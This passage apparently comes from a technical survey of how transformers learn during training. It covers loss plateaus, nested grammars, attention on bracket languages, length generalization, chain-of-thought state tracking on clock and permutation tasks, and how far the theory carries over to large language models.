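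The same paper attributes the plateau's stability partly to gradient noise, although noise is supposed to help training escape saddles. Both claims can hold if most of the noise points in directions that do not lead out of the saddle, but the paper predicts this and has not shown it. Its tests of seven possible mechanisms either ruled them out or were inconclusive.

### What changes while the loss is flat

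Gopalani and Hu examined the internals of small transformers during a plateau. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first one, and then writes the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input beginning 3, 15, 4, the answer begins 3, 1, 2. The model has one layer with linear attention, so the flat regions of the softmax cannot cause its plateau.

Within about 50 training steps, the model could copy the first number, but it filled most of the remaining answer with repeated tokens. About 80% of its output tokens matched the next one. The internal vectors for different output positions also became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present at the start of training. Over the next 100 steps, the loss barely fell, but attention to the correct positions rose and the repetition decreased. The two-number model also made progress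 during its plateau that had little effect on the loss.

Their interventions make it plausible that attention plays a causal role. Multiplying the attention weights at the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they froze the embeddings and the key and query matrices at their trained values, the rest of the model learned without a significant plateau. Supplying the trained feedforward network or embeddings alone did not have this effect. Repetitive answers were also easy to learn by themselves, since the loss had no noticeable plateau on a task that only required repeating the first number.

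Language models show similar signs early in training. Gopalani and Hu measured the cosine similarity between internal vectors in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and found that it fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, to 0.43 by step 600. The collapse of the vectors is therefore not confined to toy tasks, but these measurements don't show that slow attention learning causes it in OLMo-2. Even for their small models, Gopalani and Hu don't explain why attention learns so slowly or why the vectors collapse.

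## What is known about learning nested grammars?

The useful tokens sit in fixed positions in the Markov chains of Yüksel and colleagues, but in a nested language their positions change from string to string. Theorists have proved much less about training on such data. Experimental results also seem to conflict. Some transformers learn a grammar level by level, with long plateaus between levels, while others learn all its parts at once.

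### A four-rule grammar

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, so it determines how often each string occurs as well as which strings exist. This one has a single placeholder, or nonterminal, S:

- S → (S), with probability 0.2
- S → {S}, with probability 0.2
- S → SS, with probability 0.2
- S → x, with probability 0.4

Starting from S and drawing a rule at random for each replacement, one can generate the string {x(x)} as follows:

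S → {S} → {SS} → {xS} → {x(S)} → {x(x)}

These choices form a tree, called the parse of the string. Their probabilities multiply to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0013.

To predict the final brace, a model has to find the matching opening brace, which is two positions back in {x} but five positions back in {x(x)}. Attention that depends only on position, as in the proofs about sparse parity, cannot do this. Strings can also be ambiguous. For example, xxx has two parses, because either the first two x's or the last two can form a unit. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* gives the English example "I saw him with the binoculars", where either person may have the binoculars. The best possible predictor weighs all parses that fit the visible text, but the training data contains only strings, so the model has to infer the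 nonterminals as well as the rules.

### The loss as a sum over subgrammars

A subgrammar consists of everything that one nonterminal can generate, such as the arithmetic expressions within a programming language. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) prove in *Unraveling Syntax* that a language model's excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum, is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars and the fixed text between them. This is because the log-probability of a string is a sum over its tokens, and each token belongs to one of these pieces. The loss within each subgrammar splits in the same way. The theorem does not involve gradient descent, so it holds for any model at any point in training.

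A second theorem, which assumes that the model treats a subgrammar the same way in every context, shows how recursion multiplies errors. If S becomes x with probability p and "(S and S)" otherwise, a string contains 1/(2p − 1) expansions of S on average, and the excess loss grows in proportion to that number. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.55 raises both fivefold.

Under the same assumption, a corollary gives the total excess loss by weighting each subgrammar's own excess loss by how often the subgrammar occurs. This formula lacks a term for the choice between subgrammars. Suppose S leads to A or B with equal probability, A always produces *a*, and B always produces *b*. A model that assigns 90% probability to *a* and 10% to *b* makes no error within either subgrammar, so the formula gives an excess loss of 0, but the actual excess loss is 0.51.

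In the experiments, small transformers learned a few hand-written, unambiguous grammars, and the loss on all the subgrammars fell together. Schulz and colleagues contrast this with children, who learn simple structures first. The sum alone does not explain the result, and they note that one can construct models that learn the subgrammars in sequence. Their proof of parallel learning assumes that a gradient step that improves the model on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They believe that their transformers satisfy this condition but have not tested it.

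The condition also does not determine the speed of learning. The model with two separate products in the previous section satisfies it exactly, since the products share no weights, but it learned one product long before the other, with a plateau in between. Learning can therefore be parallel in the sense of the proof while the loss still falls in steps.

### Finding rules through correlations

Schulz and colleagues describe their result as a striking contrast to Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in which transformers learned a grammar in stages. The theory behind those stages starts from correlations, and *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extends it to sentences whose trees vary in shape.

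Their grammars have L levels with v symbols each. Every symbol can expand into any of m₂ pairs or m₃ triples of symbols on the next level down, drawn at random when the grammar is created. The learner sees a sentence and has to name the symbol at the root of its tree. Without recursion, the language is finite and therefore regular, but it is far too large to memorize. With three levels, eight symbols per level and 16 triples per symbol, a single tree shape produces more than 10¹⁶ sentences.

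The proposed mechanism relies on the fact that a nonterminal chooses its rule independently of the rest of the tree. If a nonterminal z is twice as common under one root as under another, each pair that z can produce is also twice as common there, apart from chance occurrences of the same pair. Pairs with the same parent therefore have the same pattern of correlations with the root. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

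1. It measures how each pair of adjacent symbols correlates with each possible root.
2. It drops the pairs with weak correlations and groups the others by their pattern. Each group becomes one nonterminal.
3. It does the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations due to the pairs inside them, and assigns each triple to one of the existing groups.
4. It marks every place in the sentences where a nonterminal could occur and repeats the procedure one level up.

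Ambiguity causes false detections in the last step. For example, ab may be a genuine pair in one sentence and part of the triple abc in another. Parley and colleagues prove that the false detections become negligible as v grows, and that the algorithm recovers the rules if given the exact correlations.

With a finite sample, the algorithm has to distinguish the correlations from noise. The weakest ones it needs belong to triples at the bottom of the tree, and they shrink with every level between the triple and the root. With P training sentences, the noise in such a correlation is of order 1/√(v m₃ P). It falls below the signal when P reaches about

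(2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1),

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol turns into a pair. For L = 3, v = 8, m₂ = 2, m₃ = 16 and p₂ = 1/2, this is about 33,000 sentences, up to a constant factor.

This number is proven only for estimating the correlations. Deep networks are conjectured to need the same amount of data, and Parley and colleagues tested this by training networks on grammars of different sizes. If the conjecture is right, the learning curves should coincide once the amount of data is divided by the predicted number. They did for convolutional networks, including on grammars with substantial ambiguity, where the predicted number grows like v⁵.

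Transformers were tested only on grammars with m₂ = 1 and m₃ = v, for which the predicted amount of data is proportional to v² at any depth. The curves coincided again, but because m₂ was fixed, the test can't show how the required data depends on it. Matching exponents also don't prove that a network follows the four steps, since another method limited by the same correlations could need just as much data.

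Predicting a sentence's last token depends on correlations between that token and groups of earlier tokens. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* tests this task on the same kind of grammar. The transformers were trained on sentences of all tree shapes and tested on the shape in which every symbol turns into a triple, which makes up only about one in 8,000 training sentences. The loss fell in stages, with plateaus close to the values calculated from the grammar for predictors that use more and more of the tree. The calculation does not predict how long each plateau lasts.

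### Dense and sparse grammars

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) measures how long the plateau lasts and finds grammars for which it disappears. Each sentence in the languages it studies has four tokens. A root produces two hidden symbols. The first produces tokens 1 and 2, and the second produces tokens 3 and 4. A two-layer transformer has to predict token 4 from the other three. Token 3 is its sibling, produced by the same hidden symbol, while tokens 1 and 2 help only through their connection to the root.

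All symbols come from a vocabulary of size V, so each parent has V² possible pairs of children. The probabilities of these pairs are random, and a parameter β controls how unequal they are. The effective number of rules per symbol grows as a power of V when β is below 2 (a dense grammar), but stays small however large V is when β is above 2 (a sparse grammar).

| Grammar | Time to learn from token 3 | Time to use all three tokens |
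|---|---|---|
| Dense, β = 1.2 | V^1.00 | V^3.04 |
| Boundary, β = 2 (smaller model) | V^0.73 | V^2.06 |
| Sparse, β = 6 | V^0.44, in a single drop | V^0.44, in the same drop |

Doubling the vocabulary of a dense grammar doubles the time to the first drop in the loss but multiplies the time to the second drop by eight. At a vocabulary size of V = 48, the second drop came roughly a thousand times later than the first. The loss did not plateau in the sparse grammar, even though tokens 1 and 2 contributed relatively more information there than in the dense one.

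These exponents are fits over a narrow range. The fit for the second stage covers vocabularies of 12 to 48 symbols, and its exponent of 3.04 has an uncertainty of 0.34. The exponent of the first stage also depends on the point in the drop up to which time is measured. It is about 1 for the halfway point but 1.45 for the point where 10% of the drop remains.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derive the powers V and √V for a much simpler model, a table with one trained number for each pair of a token and its successor. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so when noise dominates, the training time is proportional to

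(distance the number has to move) × (noise) / (signal).

In a sparse grammar, each pair that occurs makes up around 1/V of the data. Its average gradient is of order 1/V, the noise is of order 1/√V, and the distance grows only like log V, so the time is of order √V log V. In a dense grammar, every pair has a probability near 1/V², so the noise is of order 1/V. If C is the typical correlation between the two tokens, the signal is C and the distance is V²C. C cancels, so the time is of order V. The optimizer matters as much as the grammar, since with plain gradient descent the powers would be V and V² instead.

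This scaling argument describes the start of training and is not a convergence theorem. It matched experiments that trained the table itself on batches of two examples. For sparse grammars, it requires batches smaller than V, whereas the transformers used batches of 128 with V no larger than 48. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta therefore offer it only as a heuristic for transformers. They do not derive the V³ law for the second stage, which matters more for nesting because the model starts to use the hidden symbols then.

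### When is learning staged?

The extreme case of one rule per symbol suggests why sparse grammars have no plateau. In that case the root determines all four tokens, the language has only V strings, and token 1 predicts token 4 about as well as token 3 does. In a dense grammar, many pairs can stand for the same hidden symbol, and each pair by itself is rare and only weakly related to token 4. To use the pairs well, the model has to learn which ones are equivalent. The depth experiments fit this explanation. At β = 6, one attention layer did as well as two, but at β = 2 only the two-layer model reached the lowest possible loss. The fast learning of sparse grammars may be closer to memorizing a short list than to learning a hierarchy.

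Schulz and colleagues name two differences from earlier work that might explain why their models learned in parallel. The earlier grammars produced only finite languages, and the earlier models predicted only the last token. Both are true of the sparse grammars of Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, which the transformers learned in a single drop, so neither feature is enough to cause stages. Sparsity is more promising, because the hand-written grammars probably have few rules per nonterminal and small vocabularies, which would make any plateau short.

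This settles only part of the disagreement, because the two groups divide the loss in different ways. Schulz and colleagues divide it by which subgrammar a token belongs to. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta follow one token and ask how much of its context the model uses. Both descriptions would be correct if a model first learned short-range statistics in every subgrammar and later learned long-range structure in each. One could test this by training a transformer on every token of a dense grammar and plotting the loss both ways.

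### Many attention patterns for the same brackets

A different question for bracket languages is whether a model that predicts well must have found a particular method. Programs normally check brackets with a stack, a list from which they remove the latest open bracket when it closes. The corresponding attention pattern puts the weight on the last unmatched open bracket. Small transformers learn bracket languages with limited nesting. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), two-layer models with one head matched distant brackets with 98.2% to 100% accuracy, for 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. When depth was unlimited, transformers in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) succeeded only on strings of up to 64 symbols.

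Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that the stack-like pattern is one of many that work. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In the string {()(), the two round pairs do not affect what may come next, so the contributions of the brackets in each pair to the second attention layer's output should cancel. Otherwise, enough closed pairs would outweigh the open brace.

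With uniform attention, the contributions of an open bracket and its partner cancel if their value vectors are opposite. If the open bracket gets twice as much attention, they still cancel if the partner's value vector is twice as long. The ratio between the two attention weights can take any value, as long as it doesn't depend on which closing bracket comes last in the string. Wen and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, this balance condition is necessary for optimal predictions at every length, and they construct a model for which it is sufficient. Even uniform attention satisfies the condition, and transformers they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

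Ordinary training also produced many different attention patterns, most of which did not look like a stack. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on two bracket types with a maximum depth of four, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. They compared the attention patterns from 40 random starts on a single 16-symbol string. The average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

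They conclude that there is no evidence of an implicit bias towards stack-like attention, but training may still have other implicit biases. The max-margin theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues predicts concentrated attention because the output layer is frozen and only attention is trained. In the bracket models, the value vectors and the feedforward network are trained too, so very different attention patterns can produce the same predictions. Supporting a claim about implicit bias therefore requires specifying what training is supposed to select, such as the direction of certain weights or the predictions on unseen strings, and testing that over many initializations. The attention pattern of one trained model is weak evidence for such a claim.

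The solution that training finds also depends on the rest of the setup. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to give each combination of type and depth its own code, the average difference between patterns fell to 0.24. The order of the training data can matter too. Schulz and colleagues trained 30 two-layer models on a Python-like grammar from scratch, and another 30 that spent the first 20 epochs on one of its subgrammars. The average similarity between different models' attention layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.249 without the initial subgrammar training and 0.303 with it.

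In other tasks, attention does resemble the natural algorithm. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) reports that when transformers had as many layers as the tree that generated the data, their attention maps were compatible with belief propagation, the standard algorithm for inferring hidden symbols on a known tree. But this does not rule out other algorithms that would predict equally well.

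### The missing convergence proof

There seems to be no proof yet that gradient descent trains a softmax transformer to convergence on a nested grammar. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs suitable weights by hand. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) proves results about generating tree-structured text from a limited context. Its theorems use the best possible predictor for that context in place of a trained transformer, and only experiments connect the two.

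The closest training result is for a convolutional network. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies grammars in which each symbol has m rules, and each rule replaces it with exactly s symbols. No two symbols share a right-hand side, so the grammar is unambiguous. The network has one layer for each of the grammar's L levels, and training proceeds one layer at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the root from the first group of s symbols on its level. Groups with the same parent imply the same probabilities for the root, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, and the next layer can treat that output as a single symbol. The algorithm of Parley and colleagues uses the same principle.

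Ren and colleagues prove that about m^L examples are enough, up to smaller factors, and that the number of gradient steps is polynomial in the same quantities. Earlier work conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples. For m = 4, s = 3 and L = 3, these estimates are 64 and roughly 10¹⁶ examples, respectively. The theorem requires groups with different parents to have sufficiently different correlations with the root, a condition Ren and colleagues verify for certain randomly drawn rules.

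The proof avoids the hardest parts of the problem for a transformer. Each layer solves a convex regression problem while the others stay fixed, so there are no saddles to escape. The network is also given the grouping of symbols in advance, because every group has the same size. A transformer would have to find the groups through attention, and their positions would differ between sentences when the trees vary. Parley and colleagues, whose grammars have varying trees, consider a mathematical description of gradient descent for deep networks "well beyond the state of the field".

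## When does the learned solution work on longer inputs?

Most guarantees so far cover only the lengths used in training. The one-layer model for even pairs fails on longer strings because each position has its own weights. Removing the positional encodings is not enough, because a transformer may still learn a method that works only up to a certain length.

### Shortcuts

An automaton takes 100 steps to read a string of 100 symbols, but a transformer has far fewer layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a transformer a shortcut if it reproduces an automaton's states with far fewer layers than the string has symbols. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows logarithmically with the string's length. Each symbol defines a function from the current state to the next, and two neighbouring functions can be composed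 into one, so seven rounds of pairing reduce 100 functions to one.

One layer is enough to compute parity up to any fixed length. Attention counts the b's by averaging, and a feedforward network looks up whether the count is even. The feedforward network has to store the answer for each count, and it learns answers only for counts that occur in training. In a random string of 100 symbols, the number of b's is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time.

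Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with random strings of 100 symbols. The labels gave the state after every symbol, which helps much more than giving only the final answer. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. But on parity, accuracy fell when b's were rarer or more common than in training, and fell sharply on longer strings. Shifting the position codes at random during training, so that the model saw all of them, helped only partly. One would expect these failures from a lookup table of counts, although the experiments do not prove that the models contain one. When the transformer wrote out each state, with attention biased towards recent tokens, it stayed perfectly accurate on longer strings.

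### Languages that counting can check

The best-developed theory of length generalization without a chain of thought uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often conditions have held so far and compare the counts. Earlier work proved that an idealized learner, which prefers simple transformers that fit the data, eventually generalizes to longer strings on any language that has a C-RASP program. In experiments, transformers tend to fail on longer strings when the language has no such program.

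*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives the first complete test for whether a regular language has such a program. Parity fails the test, as does any language that requires tracking a finite group of reversible actions. The test also separates languages that look almost alike, such as the strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* and those built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on up to 150 generalized very differently on these two languages.

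The reason may be what a program can check by counting. Define the height as the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. With the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, every dip below zero must reach −2 exactly once, so a program can compare the number of dips with the number of visits to −2. With *ab* and *aabb*, a rise above zero may stop at 1 or reach 2 once. The invalid piece *aababb* reaches 2 twice, but if an *ab* comes earlier, the totals don't reveal the error, because there are two rises and two visits to 2.

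### Circuits and shuffled cups

Groups are also where a chain of thought can help most. Complexity theorists use classes of circuits to describe how much of a computation can run in parallel. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may grow polynomially in size, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In NC1, the depth can grow like the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads only a few inputs. NC1 includes TC0 and all regular languages. Most researchers expect it to be strictly larger than TC0, but the question has been open for 40 years. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, under the usual assumptions about its numerical precision.

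The word problem for a group is to decide whether a sequence of its actions cancels out. For shuffles of five cups, this means deciding whether every cup ends where it started. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve it in one pass at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Following a single cup is just as hard, because the shuffles in Barrington's construction, taken together, return either every cup to its starting place or none. Parity is the word problem for a group with two actions, flip and stay, and is in TC0.

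### A chain of named steps

Earlier convergence proofs for chains of thought covered only tasks in TC0, such as parity. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, go beyond this with a state-tracking task. Each problem lists rules that link variables, followed by the value of the first variable. With the hours of a six-hour clock as states, numbered 0 to 5, a two-step problem could be:

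b = a + 3, c = b + 5, a = 2

The model has to write b = 5 and then c = 4. The variable names are random and never repeat within a chain. They show which rule comes next, so the model needs no positional encodings.

The model has one attention layer, with a merged matrix W, and a feedforward network. Each rule or answer enters as one vector with five slots. A rule fills three of them with the new variable, the action and the old variable, and an answer fills the other two with a variable and its value. To write c = 4, the model has to attend from the latest answer, b = 5, to both that answer and the rule whose old variable is b. The feedforward network then applies the rule's action to b's value.

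Training follows a curriculum:

1. One-step problems train the feedforward network while W stays at zero. The input contains only one rule and one answer, and both matter, so even attention works.
2. Two-step problems train W while the feedforward network stays frozen. The input now contains irrelevant rules and answers that attention has to avoid.

In the first stage, a separate neuron learns each of the 36 combinations of an action and an hour, in an order that depends on the random starting weights. Let B be the largest output the model can give. The neuron for "+5 applied to 5" ends with a weight of about B for the action +5 and the hour 5, and about −B for every other action and hour. If each of the two clauses gets half the attention, the neuron's input is B when both match and zero when only one does.

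In the second stage, attention to the correct rule grows first. At the first step of the example, evenly spread attention gives both 2 + 3 and 2 + 5 a score of B/3, and only increasing attention to the correct rule can break this tie. Attention to the latest answer grows later, when the model has to distinguish b = 5 from the outdated a = 2.

The two kinds of attention must also stay balanced. Suppose the model gives 60% of its attention to the correct rule, 30% to the latest answer, and 5% to each of the other two clauses. The correct answer, c = 4, then scores 0.6B + 0.3B − 0.05B − 0.05B = 0.8B, but c = 1, which comes from the outdated value, scores 0.3B. If the model instead gives 45% to each relevant clause, c = 4 still scores 0.8B and c = 1 scores zero. Huang, Wen and colleagues show that the gradient corrects an imbalance because a wrong answer such as c = 1 becomes too likely.

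### From two steps to many

The first theorem covers tasks in which exactly one action leads from each state to each other state, as on the clock. Let d be the size of the vocabulary, including all variable names. After training only on chains of one and two steps, the model solves chains of up to order d^c steps for some constant c between 0 and 1. Its error is at most one over a polynomial in d.

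The theorem measures this error one step at a time, given correct earlier answers. A chain the model writes itself is also reliable if the error per step is far below one over the number of steps. The number of steps depends heavily on c. Ignoring constants, a vocabulary of 10,000 gives 100 steps for c = 0.5, but only two or three for c = 0.1.

Longer chains add irrelevant clauses, and each takes a little attention. The last step of a two-step problem has two irrelevant clauses, while the last step of a 100-step problem has 198. If the model gives the two clauses 1% of its attention in total, and the attention scores stay the same, it gives the 198 clauses about 50%. If the two clauses get 0.01%, the 198 get only about 1%. The proof shows that training on two-step problems reduces the attention on irrelevant clauses to order d^(−c), so the solution works on problems of up to order d^c steps.

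Training has already covered every variable name, action and state in the longer chains, and the feedforward network applies an action the same way wherever the rule appears. The only difference is that attention is divided among more clauses.

### Permutations and distractors

The second theorem concerns the full group of permutations of n states, which corresponds to following one cup through arbitrary shuffles. Many permutations now have the same effect on that cup. Of the 120 permutations of five elements, 24 send element 2 to position 4, because the other four elements can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. A model that attends to the wrong rule therefore still gets the right answer if that rule contains one of these 24 permutations. Huang, Wen and colleagues call such rules distractors. They argue that training can reach a low loss without concentrating attention sharply, because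 attending to a distractor doesn't cause errors.

But this count does not explain why permutations are so much harder than the clock. A random permutation has the right effect with probability 1/5 (24 of 120), and a random action on the six-hour clock has the right effect with probability 1/6. In a five-step chain, at least one of the four other rules gives the same answer 59% of the time for permutations and 52% of the time for the clock, so the training signal against imprecise attention should be almost equally strong in both tasks.

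Another possible explanation comes from the proof. For permutations, a neuron ends up giving a matching action about n times as much weight as a matching state, while for the clock it gives them equal weight. The unequal weights make it harder to keep attention balanced between the rule and the latest answer.

Computational hardness doesn't rule out the stronger guarantee either. The formal conditions of the first theorem allow any group to act on itself, although the paper describes this case as equivalent to a clock. A chain could therefore record the arrangement of all five cups instead of the position of one. For any two of the 120 arrangements, exactly one shuffle turns the first into the second, so this task has the structure the stronger guarantee requires, and it is still as hard as any problem in NC1. Training on this version would also test the distractor explanation, because a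 random shuffle would have the right effect only one time in 120.

### Training on its own answers

For permutations, the theorem guarantees only that a model trained on chains of length 2^k also solves chains of length 2^(k+1). At the training length, at least 99% of the attention falls on the two relevant clauses. Doubling the length roughly doubles the attention on other clauses, from 1% to 2%, and the model still solves the task. At a hundred times the length, about half the attention would fall on them. According to the informal summary of the result, the model generalizes *only* by a constant factor, but the theorem doesn't prove that the model fails beyond twice the training length.

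Huang, Wen and colleagues reach longer chains by training the model on its own answers. In each round, the current model solves problems of twice the previous length, and training on these answers concentrates attention again. No variable can occur twice in a chain, so with about 1,000 variables, ten doublings reach the longest possible chain.

In these rounds, the model learns to attend correctly among more clauses, but nothing new about the permutations, because the feedforward network stays frozen. In the proof, each round trains only on the second answer of every chain, where the previous model is already almost perfect, so the labels it produces match the true ones. This avoids the usual danger of self-training, that a model learns from its own mistakes.

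The experiments that inspired this scheme, reported in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), began with addition of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, and lengthened the numbers by one digit per round. Without correct labels for the longer sums, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits. The same method extended copying from 10 symbols to over 120. But errors accumulated in multiplication and in finding paths through mazes, and the method failed on these tasks until Lee and colleagues filtered the model's answers by length or by majority vote.

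### Experiments on C6 and S5

Huang, Wen and colleagues tested both kinds of task, using addition modulo 6 (the cyclic group C6) and permutations of five elements (the symmetric group S5). They used Adam to train one-layer transformers with two attention heads on five-step chains, and let the models write whole chains without correction.

| Task and training | Result |
|---|---|
| C6, five steps | Nearly perfect up to 160 steps |
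| S5, five steps | Works only at moderately longer lengths |
| S5, then self-training on 10, 20 and 40 steps | Nearly perfect up to 160 steps |

After the last round, the S5 model worked on inputs four times as long as its most recent training inputs, although the theorem guarantees only a doubling. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rules, attention still followed the shared variable name, so the model had learned to look up names rather than positions.

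The attention maps only partly support the theory. When chains grew from 10 to 20 steps, attention to the relevant clauses fell, as predicted. For S5, attention to the correct rule weakened most in the later steps, whereas for C6, attention to the latest answer weakened, with no visible loss of accuracy. Huang, Wen and colleagues therefore conjecture that robust attention to the rules matters most, but they have not tested this by intervening on attention.

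### What the guarantees assume

The experiments relax some of the conditions under which the theorems hold:

- Gradient descent never trains both layers at once.
- W has 25 blocks, one for each pair of slots, and only two of them can change. These two compare variable names, so the model does not have to discover which slots matter. It still has to learn, for each name, to attend to the same name elsewhere.
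- A cap proportional to log d limits the model's outputs.
- Each clause arrives as one vector. An ordinary transformer would first have to assemble it from separate tokens, which usually takes another layer.
- The gradients are exact averages over all possible problems, so the theorems do not say how many examples training needs.

The theorem also requires the number of states to grow very slowly with the vocabulary size d. For the clock, it can be as large as log d, so a six-hour clock needs d to be at least about 400. For permutations, it must be of order log log d / log log log d. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, this rises to five only when d reaches about 10^144,000. A different constant would change that figure, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of very large vocabularies. The small model's success with S5 supports the predicted pattern, but the theorem does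 not cover that case.

### Why the vocabulary has to grow

According to Huang, Wen and colleagues, the theorem about permutations is the first guarantee that gradient descent trains a constant-depth transformer to solve a problem beyond TC0, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ. The theorem concerns a sequence of increasingly wide networks, because longer chains need more variable names and the model's width grows with the vocabulary.

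Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that if the alphabet is finite and a C-RASP program can produce the whole chain of thought, the problem lies in TC0. Under the idealized learning theory, a chain of thought over a fixed alphabet therefore does not guarantee length generalization on the permutation task. With standard position codes, a transformer cannot copy arbitrary strings or find the latest value of a repeatedly updated item in a way that extends reliably to longer inputs.

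This limit does not apply to the theorem of Huang, Wen and colleagues, because every step has its own name. Kraus and colleagues generalize the idea by attaching a unique "signpost" token to every input position and recording each change of value in the chain. They prove that, with unlimited signposts, a learner that is again idealized can achieve length generalization for anything a Turing machine can compute. A real model has a limited context window, so it needs only a limited number of signposts.

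The experiments used six-layer transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols. With signposts, the models handled permutations of five elements at up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording the changes as well extended this further. For parity, an ordinary chain failed on longer strings, but a chain that flips between "even" and "odd" once for each 1 in the input worked at twice the training length. The flipping chain turns the task into comparing two counts, which C-RASP programs can do.

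### How long must the training strings be?

Two steps were enough in the theorem about clocks because the format of the problems made every step alike. For arbitrary languages, no algorithm can calculate in general how long the training strings must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees every string up to some length, correctly labelled, and knows an upper limit on the size of the C-RASP program behind the labels. They prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient length, even for programs of depth two, which correspond to two-layer transformers. For any equation in whole numbers, they build a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can determine for every equation whether a solution exists.

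This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out good generalization on particular languages. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that a sufficient length is computable if the transformer rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision. A length exponential in the size of the model is then enough, and in the worst case it is necessary.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn added the number of training strings to this analysis in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). They study fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, which behave like automata that never return to a state after leaving it. If two such transformers agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on every string, because longer strings produce no new kinds of behaviour.

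A training set rarely contains all those strings, and a random string of length C seldom contains everything relevant to the task. One task is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of its alphabet. A random string of 15 letters does so about three times in a million, but at 45 letters the probability is almost one half. Tripling the length therefore makes accepted strings common, while a training set with a thousand times as many 15-letter strings would still contain few of them.

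For an alphabet of s letters and N random training strings of length up to K, the bound on the error at longer lengths is proportional to

1 / (N · a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. At K = C, this probability is s^(−C). At K = sC, it is at least one half. For s = 2 and C = 10, doubling the length from 10 to 20 raises a(K) from about 0.001 to 0.59, so the same bound needs only about one six-hundredth as many strings. Beyond that, longer strings help little and additional ones help more.

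These automata cannot cycle through their states, so the bounds do not cover parity or the clock. C also depends on constants too large to give realistic numbers for full-precision models.

The bounds concern which data are sufficient and don't address whether gradient descent succeeds. Henry and colleagues analyze one learner that picks any transformer that fits the training data and another that draws random weights until they fit. In experiments with Adam, longer training strings reduced the number of strings needed, often by a large factor, but these results exclude runs that failed to reach perfect training accuracy.

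## How far do these results carry over to large language models?

No convergence theorem covers a complete language model trained in the ordinary way. The table compares the conditions of three main results with those of a small language model trained by standard methods in *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026).

| Condition | Even pairs | Occurrence language | Clock and permutations, with a chain of thought | Ordinary language model |
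|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and heads | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 layer, 1 head | 12 layers with 12 heads each |
| Embeddings | Fixed, one per symbol and position | Fixed, one per symbol | Fixed, one vector per clause | Learned |
| Starting weights | Zero | Zero | Zero for attention, random for the feedforward network | Random |
| Trained together | Both layers | One layer at a time | One layer at a time | Everything |
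| Optimizer | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | AdamW, with a changing learning rate |
| Data | Every string up to a maximum length | Random strings | All problems of a given length | Small batches of web text |

Other recent training runs are even further from the settings the theorems cover. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) uses AdamW only for the embeddings and the output layer, and trains the other weight matrices with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update. Training data is also more mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) trains models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures such as 85% natural language, 12% code and 3% mathematics.

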